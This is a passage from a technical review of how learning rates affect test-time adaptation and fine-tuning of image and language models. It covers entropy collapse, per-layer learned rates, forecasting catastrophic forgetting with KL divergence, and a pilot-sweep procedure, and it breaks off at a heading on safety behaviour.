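Zhou and colleagues' recovery guarantee requires ζ/(αμ) to be at most εδ/2. With μ = 1, α = 0.2, ζ = 0.001 and a 10% chance of failure (δ = 0.1), the guarantee covers only target errors (ε) of 0.1 or more. If α falls to 0.05, the smallest target error it covers rises to 0.4. They also measure error relative to the best nearby model that the proxy could produce, so a system can meet its recovery target and still do much worse than one that learns from correct answers.

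Correlated inputs make recovery slower still. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly the same picture, so 64 of them contain much less information than 64 unrelated photographs. In the theory, a batch of B correlated inputs is worth only B/C independent ones, with

C = 1 + 4√ϱ/(1 − √ϱ)

Here ϱ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the dependence between inputs fades over time. At ϱ = 0.25, C is 5 and a batch of 64 inputs is equivalent to about 13 independent ones. At ϱ = 0.81, the same batch is equivalent to fewer than two.

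Correlation can also reduce the alignment itself. Zhou and colleagues measured this alignment, α, for Tent, a widely used method that minimises entropy by adjusting the scale and offset settings in a network's normalisation layers. They tested it on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. When the classes arrived in random order, the alignment was 0.171 and Tent raised accuracy by 14.66 percentage points. When long runs of images came from the same class, the alignment fell to −0.028 and Tent lowered accuracy by 12.65 points, with no gain on any of the 15 corruptions. A lower rate would have slowed the damage but not produced a gain.

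The sign of the measured alignment separated success from failure in these tests, but its size did not predict the gain well across datasets. CIFAR-10-C, a similar benchmark of small images, had the lowest positive average alignment, 0.066, and the largest gain, 22.96 points. CIFAR-100-C had an alignment of 0.705 and a gain of 14.13 points. Measuring alignment also requires correct labels, so an operator needs a labelled sample that resembles the inputs in use, including their order.

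### How minimising uncertainty ends in collapse

A classifier can minimise the proxy perfectly, reaching zero entropy, and still be useless if it gives the same answer to every input with complete confidence. Adaptation is most likely to move the model toward this solution when a shift in the data has already skewed its predictions toward a few classes.

Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, explain how the tilt arises in models such as CLIP. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and chooses the class whose text has the most similar vector. Noise and blur make the vectors of different images more alike. Suppose that all the vectors in a batch lie within a distance r of one common direction, and that the class nearest to this direction leads every other class by a similarity margin m greater than 2r. Every image then has the same top class, and the average probability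 of that class is at least

1 − (K − 1) · exp(−(m − 2r)/T)

K is the number of classes, and T is a constant that sets how sharply the model converts similarities into probabilities. With 10 classes, m = 0.1, r = 0.02 and T = 0.01, the average probability is at least 97.8%, whatever the images show.

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) describes a similar process in medical imaging. The shift makes the clusters of feature vectors for different classes drift and partly merge, while the classifier's boundaries stay fixed. The model therefore predicts some classes too often even before it starts adapting.

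Entropy minimisation makes the tilt worse. Each step raises the model's score for its current top class the most, and *ZeroSiam* (2025) points out that this happens whether or not that class is correct. Kang and Guo prove that once every image in a batch has the same top class, the average probability of that class is at least exp(−H̄), where H̄ is the average entropy. This minimum is 50% at an average entropy of 0.69, 90% at 0.1 and 99% at 0.01. As the proxy loss approaches zero, the average probability of that class approaches 100%.

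If the system keeps its updates, the model already favours the dominant class when the next batch arrives. More of its predictions are wrong, so the next update is worse too. Huang and colleagues observed this with TPT, which adapts CLIP by tuning the text prompt that CLIP compares with each image. Without resets, accuracy was 50.6% on the first 500 images, 17.4% on the third 500 and about 3% by the end.

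They then varied how many errors entered the updates. TPT learns from altered views of each image, such as crops, and the experimenters used the true labels to select views that CLIP classified correctly. With only correct views, and still without resets, accuracy was 64.1% on the first 500 images and 65.8% on the last group. It remained near 60% when they replaced a fifth of the correct views with misclassified ones. When they replaced half, accuracy was 29.4% on the first 500 images and 1.8% on the next 500. Somewhere between these two levels, the updates began to reinforce the model's mistakes.

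A change of proxy can reduce the risk. Kang and Guo start from the mutual information between images and predictions:

I = H(p̄) − H̄

where p̄ is the average prediction over the batch. Maximising I rewards confidence on each image and variety across the batch. This is too weak once all the predictions in a batch are identical, because the two terms then cancel, whichever class dominates. Their method therefore also penalises the model for departing from an estimated mix of classes. It estimates the mix from the order in which the unadapted model ranks the classes in the first few batches, since ranks exaggerate the initial tilt less than probabilities do. It also balances the two parts of the loss so that their gradients have similar sizes.

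Kang and Guo compared this method with earlier ones on seven models and three benchmarks, and it was the most accurate in 20 of the 21 combinations. It stops updating its estimate of the class mix after the first batches, which could become a problem if the true mix changes later. The simpler medical-imaging method gives each predicted class equal weight in the entropy loss, so that the most frequent class cannot dominate the gradient.

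### Rates and stream lengths in image models

Huang and colleagues also tested how the learning rate affects TPT and TPS on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are hard for standard classifiers. TPS shifts CLIP's text vector for each class. Both methods took one step per image and then reset.

| Learning rate | TPT accuracy (%) | TPS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.87 | 47.87 |
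| 0.0001 | 48.09 | 51.96 |
| 0.001 | 49.68 | 56.05 |
| 0.005 | 52.03 | 58.47 |
| 0.01 | 52.71 | 58.75 |
| 0.05 | 47.44 | 59.05 |

Raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.05 turned TPT's gain of nearly five points into a small loss, but 0.05 was the best rate tested for TPS. The two methods use the same model, the same images and nearly the same proxy, but they adjust different numbers. An operator who changes which weights are updated therefore has to choose the rate again.

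Several small steps can also work much better than one large step. Ten steps at 0.005 gave TPT an accuracy of 55.96%, against 47.44% for one step at 0.05, although the rates add up to the same total. With small steps, the system recalculates the gradient at each step, so the η² terms do less damage. However, ten steps took about eight times as long as one.

Learning only from confident views helped TPS more than raising the learning rate did. TPS normally learns from only the 10% of views on which CLIP is most confident. When it learned from all views, accuracy at the default rate of 0.005 fell from 58.47% to 50.75%. Raising the rate tenfold from the default added only 0.58 points.

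A badly chosen rate can do far more harm when the system keeps its updates. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, ran several methods on the ImageNet-C sequence repeated 20 times, at their usual rates and at 10 and 50 times those rates. The accuracy of CoTTA, which trains the model on the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself, fell from 52.8% at the usual rate to 4.1% at 10 times that rate and 0.1% at 50 times. The unadapted model scored 18.0%. AdaContrast was much less sensitive, scoring 18.8%, 19.6% and 12.4% at the same three settings, but at its usual rate it was only slightly more accurate than the unadapted model.

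Other evidence suggests that adaptation can be stable. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C using the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001. They then ran it for 256 batches of heavily corrupted images without a reset and found no collapse. Accuracy on images with random noise rose from 74.37% when that corruption first appeared to 76.37% when it returned 160 batches later. Accuracy on blurred images also rose, from 86.52% to 86.67%.

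Stream length probably explains much of the difference between these results. Sójka and colleagues also tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C, but repeated the standard sequence of corruptions 20 times, which takes nearly 47,000 updates at their batch size of 64. Tent's average accuracy was 20.1%, against 56.5% for the unadapted model. Guha Majumdar and Saha used a model of the same family with the same unadapted accuracy at that level of corruption. Settings differed between the two studies, so stream length may not be the whole explanation. Even so, stability over 256 batches is weak evidence that a model will remain stable over the next 40,000.

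In a separate test by Guha Majumdar and Saha, little of Tent's benefit came from gradient updates. They tried 15 corruptions at five levels of severity, starting from the original model each time. Tent raised average accuracy by 13.29 points, while recomputing the normalisation statistics for each batch, with no gradient step, raised it by 12.17. The gradient updates added only about one point on average, although they added more on the most difficult images.

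Tent also lowered accuracy in 6 of the 75 conditions. These were mild changes, such as slightly altered brightness, on which the original model was already about 90% accurate or better. The largest loss was only 1.14 points, but such nearly normal inputs may be the most common in deployment, and an average over severe corruptions does not show these losses.

### Learned rates for each layer and step

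Language models can fail just as abruptly. On the same mixed set of tasks, Xu and colleagues compared the fixed rate of 0.05 with a single learned rate for the whole model at each step and with separate learned rates for each layer. The table gives the average loss on the correct answers, so lower is better.

| Steps | Llama 3.3 70B, fixed | Llama, learned per step | Llama, learned per layer and step | Qwen3 32B, fixed | Qwen, learned per step | Qwen, learned per layer and step |
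|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.17 | 1.66 | 2.18 | 2.13 | 2.11 |
| 2 | 5.85 | 2.14 | 1.67 | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 9.68 | 2.19 | 1.68 | 2.18 | 2.08 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 11.59 | 2.20 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.08 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 11.50 | 2.27 | 1.70 | 2.17 | 2.09 | 1.89 |

Learning a separate rate for each step prevented the sudden damage that the fixed rate did to Llama, but it never lowered Llama's loss by more than 0.07, and taking five steps was worse than taking none. Any standard schedule, such as a steady decay, is a special case of one rate per step, so these results suggest that a better schedule alone would have helped Llama little. Most of Llama's improvement came from treating its layers differently.

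The first-order formula explains why this can help. The inner product of the prompt and answer gradients is a sum of separate contributions from each layer. If layer l has its own multiplier s_l, the first-order change in the answer's log-probability becomes

η Σ s_l ⟨g_x, g_y⟩_l

Suppose three layers contribute 4, 1 and −3. With all multipliers set to 1, the total is 2η. Setting the third multiplier to zero raises the total to 5η. The system does not have access to g_y during deployment, but it may be able to learn which layers usually help for a given kind of prompt.

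Xu and colleagues' auxiliary network does this. Its inputs are the current step number, the planned number of steps, and a summary of the prompt taken from the model's first and last layers. For each layer, it outputs two multipliers on the base rate of 0.01, one for each weight matrix that the method adapts. The multipliers cannot be negative, so the network can cancel a harmful update to a layer but cannot reverse its direction.

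To train the network, Xu and colleagues let the language model adapt to a prompt for zero to five steps, then measure its loss on the known answer and adjust the network to reduce that loss. They treat each prompt gradient as fixed, ignoring how each multiplier changes the gradients at later steps. An exact calculation would have to include this effect, which requires second derivatives that take a lot of computation. After training, the network needs only the prompt.

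Xu and colleagues do not isolate why the learned multipliers are largest at the first step, but two features of the method would favour this pattern. The first gradient is computed from the released weights, before the model has begun to fit the quirks of the prompt. Later gradients are computed after the model has learned the most useful information in the prompt, so they may improve the answer less.

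The other feature is LoRA's initialization, which sets B to zero and A to small random values. The gradient for A is proportional to B, so only B moves on the first step. From the second step on, both matrices move, and their product can grow much faster than before. A large first step followed by small ones compensates for this. The initialization may also help explain why the fixed rate affected Llama so little on the first step and so much on the second.

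The comparison does not show that every fixed rate fails. The learned rates came from a network trained on known answers, while the fixed rate had no comparable tuning. The fixed rate, 0.05, was also five times the base rate that the network scaled, and a lower one might have avoided the worst damage to Llama. Using the average multipliers for all prompts reduced the gains, which suggests that the network does respond to the individual prompt.

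A lower loss did not always produce better text either. One step with layer-wise rates cut Llama 3.3's loss by a quarter, but the overlap between its answers and the reference answers fell slightly, from 0.233 to 0.224. After five steps, the overlap had risen to 0.273. Five steps with learned rates lowered the three-billion-weight Llama model's overlap on open questions from 0.277 to 0.251.

### How far to adapt to one prompt

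When a prompt contains worked examples, the system can use them to decide how far to adapt. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (Wakayama, 2026) analyses this case. The system holds out each example in turn, predicts its answer from the others and records the error. It then adapts to try to correct these errors. Part of each error reflects something real about the task, and the rest is noise, from sources such as mislabelled examples.

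Wakayama approximates the model as linear near its released weights, which is reasonable for a few small steps on a limited set of weights. The errors then split into independent patterns. If λ measures how strongly the adjustable weights affect a pattern, k steps at rate η correct a share of it equal to

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

The best share to correct is λ/(λ + n), where n is the ratio of noise to real signal. Correcting more than this fits the noise.

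With λ = 1 and a rate of 0.1, a prompt whose noise is nine times its signal has a best share of 10%, which takes one step to reach. If noise and signal are equal, the best share is 50%, which takes about seven steps. If the signal is nine times the noise, the best share is 90%, which takes about 22 steps. No fixed number of steps suits all three prompts. At low rates, doubling the rate has roughly the same effect as doubling the number of steps, so no fixed rate suits all three for a given number of steps either.

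For a single pattern, adapting the model beats leaving it alone only while the corrected share is less than twice the best share. On the noisiest of the three prompts, two steps correct 19% and still help slightly, but three steps correct 27% and make the model worse than no adaptation would. A single step at a rate of 0.3 would also be too much.

The corrected patterns must also matter for the user's question. A model can fit the worked examples very well by changing weights that have little to do with that question. More steps do not solve this recurring alignment problem.

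Wakayama picks the candidate number of steps under which the observed errors would be most probable. A theorem limits how misleading this probability can be, but it does not guarantee that the chosen number gives the most accurate answer to the user's question.

Wakayama tested the method with 2,000 tasks on DistilGPT-2, a very small language model. Each prompt gave ten pairs of digits that followed a hidden rule, and in the noisy tasks each answer had a 55% chance of being replaced by a random digit. The mean squared error on a new question was 0.0747 with no adaptation, 0.0734 with eight steps for every prompt, and 0.0719 when the method chose the number of steps for each prompt. This last improvement over no adaptation was statistically reliable but small, at about 4%. The method tended to choose fewer steps for noisy prompts, as the theory predicts.

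In a second test, Wakayama compared ways of choosing which parts of the model to update. Choosing the parts most relevant to the new question gave better answers than choosing at random. Choosing the parts that captured the most about the examples tended to improve the fit to those examples, but often did not improve the answer.

An ordinary prompt has no worked examples, so this method has no errors to learn from. An operator could adapt the model to the first half of a long prompt and check whether its loss falls on the second half. This check would catch a rate that is far too high, but a model can get better at predicting the rest of a document while getting worse at answering questions about it.

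## Forecasting how much a model forgets

A system that keeps its updates may forget older abilities because the new data usually contain few examples of them. An operator can measure this forgetting by comparing the updated model with the released one and recording the rise in loss on old data or the drop in accuracy on tests of older abilities. The learning rate affects forgetting so strongly that a few trial runs at different rates can give a useful forecast.

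### Why larger steps do more damage

Suppose the released weights are at the minimum of the loss on old data, where its gradient is zero. Moving them a small distance d raises that loss by about hd²/2, where h is the curvature in the direction of the move. One update on new data moves the weights by η‖g‖, where g is the gradient on the new data, so

forgetting ≈ ½hη²‖g‖²

gain on the new data ≈ η‖g‖²

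Halving the learning rate halves the gain but cuts forgetting to a quarter. *PaLoRA* (2026) derives the same two scaling rules for low-rank updates and uses them to find the step that makes the most progress without exceeding a set limit on forgetting.

A lower learning rate usually needs more steps to learn the same amount, so how much it reduces forgetting depends on the directions of those steps. Two half-size steps in the same direction end where one full step would, and cause the same forgetting. If the steps go in unrelated directions, two half-size steps cause half the forgetting of one full step. Over a long run, forgetting depends on the learning rate times the number of steps when the steps share a direction, and on the squared learning rate times the number of steps when their directions are unrelated.

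*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports both patterns in the same models. The models had learned a set of rules for generating sequences, some of which were absent from the fine-tuning data. At three learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.0003, how often the models still used the deleted rules depended on the rate times the number of steps. How much a simple classifier could read from their internal activations depended on the square of the rate times the number of steps. If these relationships hold, cutting the rate tenfold and training for ten times as many steps suppresses a behaviour just as much, but the internal information gets only a tenth as far through its decline. A low rate therefore does little to protect a behaviour that the new data consistently discourage, although the model may keep the knowledge behind it.

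In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four language models of about a billion weights each on a dataset of assistant conversations and tracked their scores on six tests of general ability. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher learning rates scored lower. The researchers compared models at the same loss because a model trained at a higher rate for the same number of steps has usually learned more, which could itself explain its extra forgetting.

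To explain the gap, Rofin and colleagues measured how far the models' internal features rotated. The activations in each layer vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and the researchers calculated the average angle between those directions before and after fine-tuning. For individual updates early in training, the angle grew roughly in proportion to the step size, while each further increase in step size produced a smaller additional reduction in loss.

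For example, suppose that a step of size s lowers the loss by s − 0.4s² and rotates the features by 0.1s radians. A step of size 1 lowers the loss by 0.6 and rotates the features by 0.1 radians, while a step of size 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.4 and rotates them by 0.05. If steps of the same size always have the same effect, lowering the loss by 1.2 takes either two large steps, which rotate the features by 0.2 in total, or three small steps, which rotate them by 0.15. The large steps rotate the features a third more for the same reduction in loss.

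Most of the difference between learning rates appeared near the start of fine-tuning. A deployed system that takes only a few steps may never get past this stage, so a pilot should measure the first updates separately.

The loss on new data is usually highest at the start, too. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper bound on the forgetting from each step that is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. To keep this bound constant, the rate must fall as the loss rises. If the loss jumps from 1 to 4, the rate must halve. This conflicts with the tracking formulas, which give a higher rate after a sudden shift. Those formulas account only for how soon the model fits the new data, so an operator who uses them also needs to estimate how much a temporary increase in the rate would make the model forget.

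Some of the early damage may be temporary. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a collapse in performance during fine-tuning that partly reverses once the model has learned the new facts. Changing the learning rate and batch size changed the number of steps to the lowest point by a factor of three, but the model's accuracy on the new facts at that point was nearly the same each time. Higher rates made the collapse deeper. A pilot that stops at the lowest point will therefore overstate the lasting damage. Measuring only the final model will miss a period of poor performance that users would experience.

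### Sharpness and raising a decayed rate

Some models forget much more than others at the same learning rate. One reason may be how their developers ended pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, written L in the tracking formulas. Plain gradient descent is stable only at learning rates below 2/L, so a sharper model needs smaller steps.

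During training at a constant learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then fluctuate around that limit. At a rate of 0.001, the limit is 2,000. If the developer lowers the rate to 0.0001, the limit rises to 20,000, and the model can move into much sharper regions of the loss. Raising the rate back to 0.001 could then leave the sharpness at ten times the limit. Language models use noisy batches and optimisers such as Adam, so these numbers don't apply to them directly, but there is evidence of a similar pattern.

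Calculating the sharpness of a large model exactly takes too much computation, so Rofin and colleagues estimated it by making small random changes to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. This estimate rose during pretraining in all five language models with saved pretraining checkpoints. Two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which raises the learning rate to a peak, holds it there and lowers it at the end. In both, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate started to fall.

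When successive SmolLM3 checkpoints were fine-tuned at high learning rates, forgetting and feature rotation both jumped at the point where the pretraining rate began to fall. The timing suggests that learning-rate decay caused the change, although Rofin and colleagues say that their evidence linking decay to sharpness is correlational. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) offers supporting evidence that controlling sharpness during pretraining reduces later forgetting.

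Limited capacity could also explain why longer pretraining makes some models forget more. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6 million weights on different amounts of text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight had little spare capacity, so learning more Spanish made its English worse, while one pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without this loss.

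Capacity cannot be the whole explanation. Marek and colleagues also pretrained models of the same size to the same loss at different learning rates, and those pretrained at higher rates forgot less when fine-tuned. The sudden change in SmolLM3 when its learning rate began to fall is also hard to explain by capacity alone.

An operator who can choose among checkpoints should consider one saved before the final decay, even if its initial scores are slightly worse. Developers can also plan for later training by keeping the rate constant for most of pretraining and lowering it only to prepare a release. Such a schedule can continue indefinitely. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) tested one on image models trained first on ImageNet and then on the scene dataset Places2. When some ImageNet images were mixed into the second stage, these models kept more of their ImageNet accuracy than models trained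 with the usual cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the rate along a cosine curve.

The old peak rate may still be too high for a longer run. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) reports that the best peak rate falls as the total number of steps increases. It also uses convex theory to design schedules for further training of two small language models. These schedules worked better than continuing at the old rate.

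### Predicting the loss when training resumes

*Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a formula to predict the loss from the learning-rate schedule:

L(t) = L₀ + A · S₁^(−α) − C · S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far. S₂ measures how much the schedule has lowered the rate, with each reduction taking effect gradually. The developer estimates the constants L₀, A, C and α from earlier training runs. If training resumes on the same kind of data, S₁ and S₂ continue from their values at the end of pretraining.

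The formula predicts that raising the learning rate again will temporarily increase the loss. Lowering the rate by Δη eventually adds about 1,000Δη to S₂, so lowering it from 0.0003 to 0.00003 adds about 0.27 and reduces the predicted loss by 0.27C. Raising the rate back to 0.0003 eventually undoes this reduction, and half of it is gone within about 700 steps. But S₁ keeps growing, so the loss can later fall below its earlier level.

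When the data change, the prediction also needs a term for the shift. Even then, it gives an average loss, which does not show whether the model has kept a particular ability. *Thomson* (2026), for example, describes further pretraining of large models. The developers tested several peak learning rates at each model size in short pilot runs, chose the one with the lowest stable training loss, and fitted power laws to the loss in the full runs. The models still lost some of their ability to handle long documents, though later stages of training largely restored it.

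### What a lower rate costs

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) show in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that choosing a rate by new-task performance alone can be misleading. They compared fine-tuning settings on several models, always training for two passes through the data. The table gives changes from the original model in percentage points, averaged over three runs. "Older abilities" is the average over a set of other tests.

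| New task and model | Learning rate | Batch size | New task | Older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.00005 | 64 | +26.1 | −10.7 |
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.00001 | 16 | +25.1 | −1.4 |
| General knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00005 | 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| General knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00001 | 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Instruction following, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00005 | 128 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
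| Instruction following, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000005 | 32 | +18.2 | −1.6 |

On tool use, the lower-rate setting scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the older abilities. On general knowledge, it was better on both measures. On instruction following, it scored over four points lower on the new task but avoided most of the loss of older abilities.

The comparison changes both the batch size and the learning rate. On tool use, the smaller batch gave four times as many steps at a fifth of the rate, so the rate times the number of steps fell by only 20%, while the square of the rate times the number of steps fell by 84%. Forgetting fell by 87%, close to the second figure, which fits the idea that scattered side effects caused most of it. Training on tool-use data does not consistently discourage older skills such as coding, so the steps may have done little systematic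 damage to them.

Joshi and colleagues propose choosing settings with an explicit forgetting budget ε:

maximise the gain on the new task, subject to an average drop in older abilities of at most ε

When forgetting was limited to two points, fine-tuning the 7B Qwen model on example answers gained 34.6 points on chemistry questions, 25.1 on tool use and only 7.3 on bar-exam questions. Without that limit, the best bar-exam setting gained 23.3 points, but the older abilities dropped by an average of 9.9. Lowering the learning rate to limit forgetting can therefore sacrifice much more of the gain on some tasks than on others.

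That bar-exam model lost about 19 points of accuracy on mathematics and 23 on instruction following, while its general knowledge barely changed. At the highest learning rates, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that required written answers, compared with 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests. Because losses vary this much, an operator should set a separate budget for each important ability, test it in the form that users will need, and forecast refusal of harmful requests separately.

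Training longer at a low rate recovers some of the missing gain, but studies disagree about how much. Marek and colleagues trained small models until they reached a target loss on new data. At low rates, the number of steps needed was inversely proportional to the rate. Below a certain rate, further reductions added steps without reducing forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found that a third pass through the data at a low rate did not fully match two passes at a higher one. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found that even ten passes at a low rate fell short of the target-task performance reached at a high rate.

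Deployed systems often have too few updates to make up for a low rate. Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, can make a higher rate safer. Marek and colleagues found that small models with replay could learn quickly at high rates with little forgetting. In other experiments, replaying text generated by the released model worked about as well as replaying real pretraining data. Models near their capacity limit still forgot. *GeRe* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also lists robustness to the learning rate among the benefits of its replay method.

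### KL divergence as an early warning

Testing every older ability after each trial takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for a less demanding measure that predicts forgetting. Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and several measures of weight change, but none differed noticeably between runs with severe forgetting and the other runs. Weight change alone is therefore a poor predictor of forgetting.

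KL divergence compares the models' output probabilities instead of their weights. If p₀ is the released model's distribution over possible outputs and p is the updated model's, then

KL(p₀‖p) = Σ p₀(y) ln(p₀(y)/p(y))

Suppose the released model gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each. If an update changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.02. If it changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. The operator averages the divergence over many tokens and inputs.

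In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the strongest evidence that KL predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to classify clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. They used 15 learning rates and several training methods, with about 500 runs per method. A quadratic curve based on KL, measured only on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%, and changes in internal activations explained 52% to 55%. On language models with three billion weights, the KL curve explained 71%.

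Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting. The correlation across their models, training methods and tasks was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. This is not directly comparable with the 71% from Shenfeld and colleagues, because that figure comes from a fitted curve and because Chen, Razin and colleagues pooled very different tasks and estimated each KL value from 100 examples.

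The individual results suggest that pooling is a large part of the problem. A one-billion-weight Llama model lost 26.2 points on other tasks after training on instruction following, with a KL of 61.1. After training on an arithmetic puzzle, it lost 24.2 points with a KL of 1,254.7. The KL was about 20 times as high for slightly less forgetting, so a curve fitted to one task would have been useless for the other. Even within a single task, a higher KL did not always mean more forgetting. After training on general knowledge, the version with a KL of 39.3 forgot more than the version with a KL of 48.4.

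Other studies show that the relationship between KL and forgetting depends on the data. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, with only six runs in each case. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the internal circuits of a three-billion-weight model because KL does not fully predict forgetting. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), helpfulness and safety scores fall as KL per token grows, and most of the fine-tuning runs have a KL per token of 0.3 or less.

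One likely reason for these differences is that KL is usually measured only on the new task's inputs. A model might change very little on tool-use prompts but a lot on medical questions. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that KL measured on the old task's inputs limits how much performance on that task can fall, provided the score has a bounded range. Controlling KL on the new task's inputs gives similar protection only if those inputs are close enough to the old ones. An operator should therefore measure KL on both sets of inputs, keep the results separate, and use them mainly to compare learning rates for the same model and kind of data.

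### Losing the ability to learn

A network that keeps training can also gradually lose its ability to learn new things, a problem called loss of plasticity. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Dohare and colleagues trained standard networks on long sequences of tasks and found that the networks eventually learned no better than shallow ones. They preserved the networks' ability to learn by continually resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values.

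Large steps can contribute to forgetting by switching off parts of the network. Many networks contain units that multiply an input x by a weight w and output the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Suppose a unit receives only positive inputs, its weight is 0.5 and the gradient for that weight is 8. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to −0.3, so the unit now outputs zero for every input. Its gradient is then also zero, so ordinary gradient steps on positive inputs cannot switch it back on. A rate of 0.01 would have moved the weight to 0.42 and left the unit working. Many language models use smoother units, which are less likely to switch off completely.

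Weights can also grow during long training, so a step of the same length changes them by a smaller proportion. A step of length 0.1 changes a set of weights of length 1 by 10%, but a set of length 10 by only 1%. Raising the learning rate restores the relative size of the step, but it can increase forgetting.

Recent work on forgetting in language models has mostly used task sequences too short to show loss of plasticity. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on three tasks in a row, and it learned each one without badly forgetting the others. Dohare and colleagues used sequences of thousands of tasks. Marek and colleagues mostly trained on a single new task, but they note that loss of plasticity may be a difficulty in longer sequences. They also cite earlier findings that too much replay can limit learning.

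Operators can test directly for loss of plasticity by periodically training copies of the current and released models on the same small, unfamiliar task at the same learning rate, then comparing how many steps each needs to reach a fixed score. If the current model needs more and more steps, it is losing plasticity, even if its scores on older abilities are stable.

### A pilot sweep

These findings suggest a procedure for forecasting forgetting before deployment:

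1. Choose five or more learning rates, from one that barely changes the model to one that clearly damages it. Use the optimiser, batch size, trainable weights and number of updates planned for deployment, and repeat each run with at least three random seeds.
2. After the first few updates and at regular intervals, measure the gain on new data, the drop in each older ability, and the KL divergence on both new and old inputs.
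3. For each older ability, fit a curve such as F = aK + bK², where F is the drop in percentage points and K is the KL divergence.
4. Use the curve to predict the results of new runs, with rates and data that played no part in the fit.
5. Choose the setting with the largest gain whose predicted forgetting, plus an allowance for prediction error, stays within the budget.

Suppose that pilot runs with KL values of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 per token cause drops of 0.3, 1.0, 3.0 and 6.0 points. The curve F = 10K + 200K², where F is the drop in points and K is the KL per token, fits these results closely. On this curve, the drop stays within a budget of two points if the KL is at most 0.078 per token.

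The operator then makes two held-out runs, with KL values of 0.07 and 0.12. The curve predicts drops of 1.7 and 4.1 points, but the measured drops are 2.4 and 3.6. In the first run, the curve underestimates forgetting by 0.7 points. Subtracting this error from the budget leaves 1.3 points and lowers the KL limit to 0.059. Two runs are too few to establish the largest likely error, so a high-stakes system needs more of them. If the errors are as large as the budget, the operator should discard the curve and rely on direct tests of the older abilities.

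Small test sets can hide forgetting of this size. For a model with 75% accuracy, a test of 300 questions has a standard error of 2.5 points. Using the same questions before and after an update usually makes the comparison more precise. If the update changes one answer in ten from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, which is still too large to check a two-point budget reliably. With 3,000 questions, it falls to about 0.6 points.

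A selective search and fewer tests can reduce the computing needed. Joshi and colleagues began with the smallest batch size and a middle learning rate, then tried lower rates if older abilities had dropped by more than two points and higher rates if they had not. In a retrospective test, this search needed four settings per task instead of 21. It matched the full sweep on two tasks, but its choice for the bar exam was 2.72 points worse on the combined score for learning and retention. Using only three of the nine tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts, led to the same choices as using all nine. The search works well for finding a promising rate, but fitting a curve may require a few more runs.

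Shortening the pilot is riskier. If the results in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* hold for the deployed model, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 suppress a behaviour about as much as 10,000 steps at 0.00001, but cause about ten times as much of the internal change. A short run at a high rate could therefore make a slow deployment look more harmful than it would be. Stopping early at the planned rate could understate the harm, because damage may still be building up, as it was on Fujimoto and Nishi's longest stream.

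The forecast applies to one released model and one way of updating it. A new release may be sharper even if its test scores are better, so the operator should repeat the sweep before using the old learning rate on it. The operator should also repeat the sweep after changing the optimiser, the trainable layers or the kind of data.

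## Forecasting the loss of safety behaviour

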